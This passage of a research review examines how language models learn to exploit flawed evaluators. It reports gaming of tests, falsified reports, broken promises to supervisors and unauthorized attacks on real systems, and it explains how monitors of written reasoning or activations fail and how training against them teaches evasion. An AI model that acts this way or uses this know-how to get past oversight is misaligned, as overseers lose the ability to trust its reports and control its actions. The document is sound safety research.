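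The random-reward copy could help answer the question. It produced at least as many exploits as the gold-reward copy, but its combined score was about 15% instead of 71%. Once the flawed suite is restored, exploitation should return at least as fast in this copy as in the gold-reward copy if leftover habits set the speed, and more slowly if the ability matters. Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed suite only after gold reward, so their experiment does not answer the question. The test would be imperfect because random rewards may damage other abilities too.

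A more demanding test would introduce a flaw that the model had never seen. Researchers who try to erase knowledge from models use a similar precaution. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains the model on paragraphs about the erased topic, excluding any that directly answer the test questions. If the model then recovers its accuracy, the knowledge must have been suppressed instead of removed. Restoring the same three flaws is more like retraining on the answers. If a model with a history of exploitation found a fourth kind of flaw faster than a model without one, habits tied to the old flaws could not easily explain the difference.

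### What the questions assumed about the evaluator

The stable score under gold reward may also be weaker evidence about the current evaluator than it seems. The direct question about acceptance was whether a "limited proxy evaluator", such as an incomplete test suite, would accept a program. The right answer is the same whichever evaluator currently supplies the reward.

After 80 steps of gold reward, a model that accurately predicted its current evaluator would expect exploits to fail. The model's high score shows that it retained knowledge of how weak tests go wrong, which the gold reward did not penalize. The score doesn't show that the model expected its own tests to be weak, or that it would look for flaws in them unprompted.

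Old and new evaluators can also share flaws. When the researchers fixed some or all of the three known flaws, they kept the rest of the incomplete test suite, so a program that handled only the tested cases could still pass. Some of the knowledge that carried over was therefore still accurate because the evaluator had not changed much. The same applies to AI judges that share flaws, and Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots.

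Before training resumes, a developer can check whether old exploits still work by scoring them with the new evaluator, which takes little compute. If the new evaluator accepts them, the policy can keep exploiting it without making any new prediction. If it rejects them and exploitation continues, the policy has found something new, though it may have done so through selection during training rather than by predicting the evaluator.

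### Removing the abilities from the model's activations

A model could have these abilities without using them. To test whether they contributed to exploitation, Beigi and colleagues removed the direction for each ability from the model's activations:

h′ = h − α × (v·h / ‖v‖²) × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction for one ability, and α sets the strength of the intervention. When α is 1, the intervention removes the entire component of h along v. Researchers call this ablation.

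Removing all three directions lowered exploitation by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Adding the three directions raised exploitation. Removing them lowered accuracy on programming tasks without an evaluator only from 61% to 59%, while removing a direction associated with success at coding lowered it to 44%. The abilities therefore seem to contribute to exploitation without being essential to ordinary programming.

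This intervention's side effects make it a poor remedy. The model produced more programs that failed even the flawed tests, and fewer partly correct programs that passed them. It therefore disrupted some honest attempts to pass the tests as well as exploits. The researchers describe the intervention as evidence about causes, not as a clean way to prevent exploitation.

If exploitation started at the final rate of 65%, a 26-point drop would also still leave it at 39%, which is substantial. The remaining exploitation might come from habits that do not depend on these abilities. Alternatively, a single direction may capture only part of each ability, so the model could still use the rest. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

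The study also covered only programming with test-based rewards and three flaws that the researchers chose in advance. An AI judge with no fixed list of tests might be harder for a policy to predict, or easier if the policy and the judge came from similar models.

### Exploitation that spreads to other tasks

Several experiments have found that policies that learn one exploit also exploit tasks where that exploit isn't possible, which suggests that they have learned more than that exploit.

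In an early test, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four kinds of task whose scoring rewarded bad answers, such as ones that agreed with a user's mistaken belief. The model then exploited the scoring of four other kinds of task 2.6 times as often as before. The increase varied from 1 to 19 percentage points. The model's written reasoning also referred more often to how its answers would be evaluated. Every training task in this test rewarded exploitation, whereas far fewer do in ordinary training.

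*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin, Huang and two co-authors, 2026) reports that exploitation can spread in both directions between quite different tasks. Training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it towards sycophancy raised its exploitation of coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

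Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor judged to be exploits rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. The models used a different exploit from the one they had learned on the puzzles, so repetition would not explain the increase, although a broader habit of looking for shortcuts might. When the researchers penalized exploits on the puzzles, the second model's rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, so correcting one task's evaluator can also reduce exploits on another.

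A policy's skill at finding loopholes can carry over to new rule systems even if the policy can't predict the evaluator accurately. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained only on real regulations found more of the planted loopholes in unfamiliar, invented systems than policies trained directly on those systems. The best version led by more than 15 percentage points. Since the policy was poor at predicting the simulator's scores, it seems to have learned something general about finding gaps in rules.

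In the coding study, the combined score also tracked misbehaviour outside programming. Beigi and colleagues asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to code and measured how often its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what developers intend. The combined score accounted for 77% of the variation in this rate between checkpoints, and it began to rise about 45 steps before the rate did. Both increased over training, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a comparable trend in a line of frontier models, where reward-seeking appeared to increase during reinforcement learning.

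## Tests that show where the knowledge sits

A habit and an attempt to please the grader can produce the same exploit. To tell them apart, researchers have to put the policy in a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour.

### Asking the policy to predict its evaluator

The most direct test is to show the policy two outputs and ask which one its evaluator will score higher. If the evaluator is usually right, the policy can predict most of its verdicts just by judging which output is better, so the informative pairs are those in which the evaluator prefers the worse output.

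On the leap-year task, a developer could show the model two programs and ask which one passes the five tests. One program uses the divide-by-four rule, and the other is right about every year except 2019. The second makes fewer mistakes over any long stretch of years, but only the first passes the tests. A model that represents the tests should answer correctly, while a model that writes the divide-by-four rule from habit has no particular reason to know the answer.

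Liu and colleagues used such a test in their simulated regulations to check whether the policy was exploiting the rules or the AI simulator that scored its plans. They paired plans written for the same prompt at the same stage of training, one that had earned points and one that had not. This gave 441 pairs, covering all 32 sets of real regulations. They then asked the policy model which plan in each pair would score higher, once with each plan first.

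The model picked the higher-scoring plan in 53.7% of 441 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. It did better when the higher-scoring plan came first (66.0%) than when it came second (41.5%), so it mostly favoured whichever plan it read first. The margin of 3.7 points is only about one and a half standard errors, so the model may have been guessing. Yet training against the same simulator had rediscovered most of the known loopholes, and about 91% of the strategies it found matched one of them. Selection alone can explain how training found these loopholes even if the model couldn't tell which plan would score higher.

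The policy was poorly placed to learn how the simulator worked. It could read the rules and the scoring criteria, but not the hidden formulas that turned a plan into a result, and training scored only 60 plans for each set of regulations. Liu and colleagues also call the model they questioned only "the policy LLM", which could mean the original model or a trained copy. The test concerns the simulator's scores, so it doesn't show how well the policy understood the loopholes in the rules themselves. When the researchers asked the policy to criticize its own strategies, it flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

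Failing a prediction test is weaker evidence than passing one. A policy that consistently predicts an evaluator's mistakes must represent something about them, even if it never uses that knowledge. A policy that fails may lack the knowledge or may have trouble with the question. In the simulated regulations, the preference for the first plan could have hidden a weak ability to predict mistakes. A policy might also have knowledge that it can use when writing but not when making a comparison, much as fluent speakers follow grammar rules they could not state.

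The policy may also be unwilling to answer. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked their model to find and use a loophole, it often refused. It almost never refused when asked only for a high score, even though the plans it then wrote exploited loopholes. Developers can also train a model to conceal such behavior. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. If that model denied knowing about the biases, the denial would not be evidence that it was unaware of them.

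### Inferring a prediction from new cases

Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing the policy's choices on new cases with the evaluator's verdicts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* did this with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which could answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A policy that could predict the judge's verdicts would therefore answer when it predicted acceptance and abstain otherwise.

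The trained models' refusals matched their judges' errors only crudely. At a strict setting, the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama models trained with these judges refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals they had known before training. They even refused 62% to 95% of those that their own judge would have accepted. For present-day capitals, one judge rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers, but the model trained with that judge refused only 5%.

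The models had apparently learned a rule about a kind of question. Llama learned it from only twelve of the 750 training questions. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. Llama refused 31% of unseen questions about former capitals when the list rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected them all. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the models named nearly all the capitals correctly, so they had not forgotten them.

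Another grader in the same study accepted 35% of wrong answers, selected by an arbitrary calculation on the text of each question and answer, so there was no pattern to predict. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones. The policy had memorized exploits that each worked on a single question, which makes this a clear case of knowledge in the optimization process.

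A close match between policy and judge would have been harder to interpret, because models trained on similar text can be uncertain about the same things without either one representing the other.

### Changing what the policy believes about its grader

A policy that predicts its evaluator may not act on the prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour shifts to match.

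The researchers trained the model on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that treat the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable because a model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, because a model might imitate the behaviour it had read about.

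Teaching a model only one belief turned out to be uninformative. A model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and users prefer its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

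gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line list comprehension or a loop over several lines. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 60 percentage points towards the grader. A model that follows users' preferences has a negative gap, and a model with a fixed habit has a gap of zero because it writes the same way in both copies.

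To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, which may explain part of this error.

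They then tested four checkpoints from an OpenAI training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model's coding style increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, whether the party with the opposing preference was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints were therefore more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents described.

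The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model could finish a programming job only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Between an early checkpoint and a late one, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% of attempts for the first copy and fell from 24% to 9% for the second. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

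A rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually measure gaps in log-odds, logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R)). The early gap is −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.7 and the late gap is 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2. The late checkpoint is far more sensitive by either measure.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the job. It may already have assumed this about its grader, although a habit of finishing jobs would produce the same result. Habit does not explain the 9%, because both copies had read about honesty and task completion, and their documents differed only in which party wanted honesty and which wanted the task completed.

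Training on exploits can strengthen this sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues took two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable unit tests, and compared each with its original version. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits the model had learned. If training had added only a habit of exploiting unit tests, the model's choice between two harmless coding styles should not have become so dependent on the grader.

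For Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, although it too had learned to exploit its tests. The documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may affect Kimi less, but Redwood's impression was that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply and reasoned less openly about reward. Two models that both exploit their tests can therefore differ greatly in how much their behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader.

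A small gap is hard to interpret. The model may not have learned what the documents say, or it may fail to recall it during a complicated task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, reports that the method needed many adjustments before it worked reliably, so a null result with a new model might only mean that the method did not suit that model. Chance variation between training runs seems less of a problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the rate of comprehensions varied by at most six points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

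A large gap can also mislead if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users. This bias should affect early and late checkpoints alike, so the gap's growth during the o3 run is better evidence than the size of any single gap. But that growth comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

The test also doesn't show whether the policy's beliefs about its real evaluator are accurate. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so a policy with a large gap might still do badly on a prediction test.

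### Showing or hiding the grader

Researchers can also leave the policy's beliefs alone and compare its behaviour with and without an obvious grader. In 2026, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a large model called Hacker-Opus on 80 of the company's training environments they knew were exploitable. They meant it as a stand-in for what a real training run might produce if the developer had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

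In tests that offered a high score, Hacker-Opus took severe unauthorized actions to get it, including simulated attacks on outside systems. Its written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy the grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out such attacks.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaviour would have earned no reward. The researchers found no sign that it was protecting itself, sabotaging research or seeking reward beyond the current task. They tentatively describe it as a model that seeks reward only within that task.

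This selectiveness suggests that the knowledge is in the policy. A habit of cheating should show up wherever the model can take the same actions, whether or not they would be rewarded. Hacker-Opus also misbehaved in ways that went beyond the exploits training had rewarded, so it was doing more than repeating them.

But a reflex can also depend on the situation, and a test with an obvious grader probably resembles a training environment in other ways, such as having a well-defined goal and a set of tools. A stricter comparison would give the policy the same task twice and change only the evidence that a grader is present.

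One of Højmark and colleagues' tests comes close to this. A user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. In one example the researchers selected, a late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Across similar tests, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts and wrote about graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32%. In at least some attempts, therefore, they took such actions without mentioning a grader in their reasoning.

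A policy may still represent a grader after every mention of one is removed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. If a policy behaves the same way with and without a visible grader, it may be acting from habit or assuming that something is always grading it.

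### A disputed case from 2024

Older experiments often lacked any test that could locate the knowledge. For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used rewards that imitated human approval to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to check each answer and 10 to check each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people accepted wrong work much more often.

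| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easy tests per problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

At first, the programming results seem to show the trained model predicting its evaluators' tests. Evaluators wrote their own tests, usually three to five for each program. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of them, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. Since training had never used these tests, Wen and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned to predict what people would test.

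A simpler explanation is that training selected for programs that handle easy cases and fail on hard ones. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with a few easy tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Programs that handle only easy cases would also pass the easy tests that people wrote later, whether or not the model represented a person checking its work.

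An activation probe gave an inconclusive result. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance at ranking flawed programs above sound ones. A similar probe had ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The model trained for approval may have had no internal sign of deception, as one would expect if its behavior were a habit. But a probe developed to detect deception that researchers had trained into a model could also miss deception that a model represents in another way.

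In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the story experiments. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that the remaining text did not contain the answer for 86% to 88% of questions. The reward model's input did not include the story at all. When they repeated the training with one of the two reward models, the resulting policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

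They then gave both models the full stories, used a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they returned to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, so missing text was only part of the explanation. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, although the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

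The original researchers defended their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that developers with limited computing power do shorten inputs and that human raters rarely have time to check a long source.

Whichever side is right about realism, the flaws make it more plausible that knowledge of the evaluator's weaknesses sits in the optimization process. If the policy has no access to the answer and the reward model cannot check it, the policy can only score higher by sounding more convincing, and selection alone can produce that change.

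### What each location predicts

The table gives the expected result of each test for each of the two places the knowledge could sit. The predictions for the policy assume that it uses its knowledge of the evaluator.

| Test | Knowledge in the optimization process | Knowledge in the policy | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which of two outputs the evaluator will prefer | About chance on pairs where the evaluator is wrong | Well above chance on those pairs | The policy favours the first option, refuses or conceals what it knows |
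| Compare the policy's choices with the evaluator's verdicts on new cases | Memorized answers or coarse rules that often depart from the verdicts | Choices follow the verdicts, including mistaken ones | Policy and evaluator share errors from similar training data |
| Give two copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards | Little difference between the copies | Each copy follows its belief about the grader | The beliefs do not take hold, or one set of documents is more convincing |
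| Give the same task with and without a visible grader | Similar exploitation in both | More exploitation when it would please the grader | A habit depends on cues that accompany graders, or the policy assumes a hidden grader |

Many policies will fall between the two columns. The early o3 checkpoint's 16-point gap on the promise task suggests that its beliefs about the grader affected some of its behaviour but left much of it unchanged.

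A policy that can predict its evaluator but does not use the prediction would predict well when asked, yet appear to act from habit in the other three tests. A policy that aims for its grader's approval but misjudges what the grader rewards would do badly on the first two tests, yet still respond strongly to a change in its beliefs. Running only one test could therefore misclassify either policy. The results described here come from different models, so they cannot be combined to diagnose any one of them.

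### When the policy recognizes the test

A policy that recognizes a test may respond to what it thinks the testers want, which can reverse the result if the policy generally tries to please its graders. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Another treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

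Each of these choices would count as evidence against reward-seeking, even though the first model's reasoning was plainly reward-seeking. A policy that recognises the other tests could distort their results too. It might give wrong answers to questions about its evaluator, or behave well when no grader is visible because it suspects that a hidden one rewards good behaviour. Such a suspicion could have contributed to Hacker-Opus's good results when no grader was evident. Its developers found that ordinary alignment tests showed little of what training had done to it.

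Only a policy with the relevant knowledge can produce this confound, because a policy with no representation of an evaluator cannot adjust its behaviour to please one. A test that finds such knowledge is therefore still informative, but if a test of a capable model finds none, the model may lack the knowledge or may be using it to pass the test.

Changing beliefs through training reduces the problem, because the prompt no longer contains a suspicious statement about the grader. The researchers searched the models' outputs for doubts about the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that their beliefs have been altered. In the o3 results, suspicion would probably have led the model to side with users or developers, as in the examples above. That would have made the gap smaller, so suspicion is unlikely to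 explain why the gap grew.

Tests before release can also miss serious problems even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. After incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier audits had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The audits may simply have left out the kinds of situations that lead to such behavior. Anthropic has since added an exercise in which a configuration mistake leaves the model no permitted way to succeed.

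## Monitoring, interpretability and training that changes how the policy uses its knowledge

Two models that write the divide-by-four function get the same score, even if one writes it from habit and the other because it has worked out which years the tests cover. A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning might tell them apart by finding a remark about the tests, and an activation probe might do so by finding a representation of the tests. Training can change whether a model acts on what it knows about the tests.

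The rule of thumb is to use such measures only for a policy that predicts its evaluator, but several of them also work against habits. For example, a monitor that reads the finished program can detect that the century rule is missing, whatever the reason.

### What written reasoning adds

Many current models reason in writing before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to monitor a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. They instructed GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for signs that the policy was passing tests without doing the task. One version of this monitor read only the policy's actions and outputs, and another also read its reasoning.

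During the run, the policy discovered two exploits that worked in almost every coding task. A simple text search could find uses of both afterwards, so the researchers could count how many the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Exploit A caught | Exploit B caught | Average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

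Letting the monitor read the reasoning reduced the share of missed exploits from 40% to 5%. Precision, the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two exploits, probably understates how often the monitor was right, because the monitor checked for any kind of misbehaviour and the text search checked only for these two exploits. The monitor detected one of them before the researchers did, and it also found exploits that worked only on single tasks.

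Monitoring a policy's written reasoning helps when the policy recognizes that it isn't doing the task. Recognizing this takes less knowledge than predicting the evaluator, but a policy acting purely out of habit may not do even that. At first, the coding model that Beigi and colleagues studied described one of its exploits as a legitimate solution, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have had little evidence of the exploit.

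A model's reasoning can also contain explicit predictions about its evaluator. Anthropic searched the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5 for cases where the model recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. It found such reasoning in 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42.1% of these cases the model argued that the tests would not check the point in question, and in another 15.5% it guessed at the answer key. So in roughly 1% to 2% of its training episodes, the model wrote down a guess about how its work would be graded and acted on it. It may have made such guesses in other episodes without writing them down.

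### When written reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor can also perform worse when it reads the model's reasoning. In one of the 2026 incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran the transcript through an offline monitor, which reviews records after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

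Anthropic attributes the mistake to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight. A monitor can therefore fail even when the policy has no strategy for evading it.

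In another incident, the reasoning helped the same monitor flag a transcript in which an internal research model had caused harm. The model had noticed the harm and written about it, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the transcript otherwise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and reviewing whatever either version flags, might have caught both incidents, but with more false alarms. Monitors that Anthropic had built specifically to block escapes from test environments reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents Anthropic tested.

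Limits on optimization may also affect how informative the reasoning is. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open-weight models on exploitable coding tasks. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the models more often described an honest attempt in their reasoning and then exploited the tests. The KL penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the program. A possible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning incurs little penalty because it stays close to what the reference model would write, while the exploit earns enough reward to outweigh its penalty. The researchers compared only a few runs and treat the link as tentative. If it holds up, a developer who adds a KL penalty to limit exploitation may also weaken the monitor.

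### The cost of training against a monitor

A monitor that recognizes exploits can also be used to penalize the policy for them. When Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced policy, it exploited its tests less often but still at a significant rate, and the share of exploits that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. A developer with no other way to detect exploits would have seen a model that passed its tests and almost never triggered the monitor.

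The exposure formula suggests why this happens. Once the monitor's verdict affects the reward, the monitor is part of the evaluator, and an exploit earns full reward only if the tests accept it and the monitor misses it:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × tests' false-acceptance rate × monitor's miss rate

The common exploit in the earlier example earned 6.1 rewards per step. A monitor that catches 95% of its uses would reduce this to about 0.3, which delays exploitation considerably. But every remaining reward goes to a use that the monitor missed, so training reinforces whatever those uses have in common. This selection can happen even if the policy does not represent the monitor.

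Developers can instead leave the monitor out of training and use it to reject answers afterwards. Baker and colleagues compared a policy trained against the monitor with an ordinary policy trained without it, giving each up to 32 attempts to produce an answer the monitor accepted. Early in training, the policy trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly and exploited no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted exploits began to rise quickly, while the ordinary policy's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the ordinary policy's attempts.

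To keep a model's reasoning informative, a developer might have to release a slightly less capable model or one that costs more to run. Baker and colleagues call this a "monitorability tax". They also point out that if developers fix only the flaws a monitor finds, the flaws it cannot find remain, and training can still reward them. They had not seen evidence of this in practice.

### Penalties and screening

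A better-designed monitor might keep working when it is part of the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote no reasoning, so their monitors read either its answers or its activations. They repeated each experiment ten times. In the main task, the model wrote programs and could exploit a flaw in the grading, which it learned to do in every unmonitored run.

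The researchers first penalized whatever an activation probe or an AI judge flagged, but most runs still ended in exploitation. They then made artificial monitors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when they were less accurate before training. As with other evaluators, consistent errors did more damage than random ones, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work in training.

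The rewards in this task show how good a monitor has to be. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Let r be the share of exploits that the monitor catches, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that pass. The average rewards are

exploit: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

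An honest attempt therefore gets more reward on average than an exploit when r > 1 − s + f. With the monitor that errs at random 10% of the time and an honest pass rate of 35%, the average reward is 0.8 for an exploit and 1.25 for an honest attempt.

The formula also shows that a monitor needs to catch a smaller share of exploits when the problems are easier. Wong and colleagues made three sets of problems, and the untrained model solved 20% of the hardest set and 49% of the easiest. If the monitor mistakenly flags 5% of honest attempts, it has to catch more than 85% of exploits on the hardest set but only 56% on the easiest. Exploitation was less common on the easier problems, but this was true even without a monitor, when an exploit always earns more reward. Without one, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in exploitation, compared with all of them on the hardest, so the average reward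 is only part of the explanation. It also doesn't explain why the 30% random-error monitor performed at least as well as the real monitors, since an exploit would earn more than honest work under it (1.4 against 0.65).

Both real monitors lost accuracy as the policy trained against them. The probe's decline came partly from changes in the policy's own activations, which might also make other interpretability tools that read those activations less reliable. On the resulting exploits, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for judges that were not, which is another sign that AI judges share flaws.

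Screening, an alternative to penalizing flagged outputs, leaves them out of the training update. An earlier benchmark compared the two on the same kind of coding task, with three runs of each setting. With a perfect monitor, exploitation was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Across all the monitors, it rose above 20% in four screened runs but only one penalized run. Penalties push the policy away from the exploits a monitor catches, while screening only removes the reward for them. Screening also leaves fewer outputs in each update, so an exploit the monitor misses has more influence. However, penalties harmed honest programming more, because a mistaken penalty teaches the policy to avoid good work.

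Penalties from a probe prevented exploitation in all three runs on that benchmark but mostly failed in the later study. The training data may explain the difference, since the successful probe was trained on examples of the same exploit and the later one on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on the exploit itself, it suppressed exploitation, although the policy's activations still shifted in new runs. Like a patch, such a probe requires the developer to know the exploit first.

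Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the monitors for two other tasks. They set the monitors to flag more outputs, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and screened with probes instead of penalizing. In the medical advice task, the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The redesigned monitors lowered this agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the biography task, the reward favoured detail, and the model could earn it by inventing facts. The redesigned judge lowered this exploitation by 86 points, although a simple penalty from a judge had not lowered it at all. The redesigned probe lowered it by only 9 points.

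A monitor used in this way changes what earns reward, so it works against habits as well as predictions. This also makes it a second evaluator, with an evaluator's weaknesses.

### Auditing a model that knows its evaluator's flaws

Interpretability is most useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could do this with a model whose motives the researchers knew. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these flaws as real.

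After reading the documents, the model knew about the flaws but exploited them only about as often as before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws, and it also began to exploit the other five, which training had never rewarded. When a news article in the prompt reported a new flaw in the evaluator's preferences, the model sometimes exploited that too, and more often than when the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians.

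Learning 47 separate habits would not lead a model to exploit flaws it was never rewarded for exploiting. Models that received the rest of the training but not the documents exploited those flaws much less, so the knowledge in the documents was an important part of the cause.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective and gave it to four teams of auditors, who knew nothing about how it had been made. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about reward-model flaws.

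| Access the team used | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found |
| Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Found |
| Training data and the model's outputs | 6 | 10 | Found |
| The model's outputs only | more than 14 | more than 70 | Not found |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. A researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also strongly active on the documents about reward-model flaws.

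This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed, because Marks and colleagues later found a simpler way to get the same result. They used a small separate model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence, and one of the documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour itself, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. The feature was active on some of these examples, while a search by meaning usually failed.

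The team without training data identified less than 15% of the model's learned behaviours. One difficulty was that it could not rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour directly. This is the same uncertainty about whether the knowledge sits in the policy or in the optimization process, and the training data would have greatly reduced it. A behaviour that never appears in the rewarded examples is unlikely to be a habit that training kept. The data are equally useful when the policy does act from habit, because an auditor can then find the exploits among the rewarded examples.

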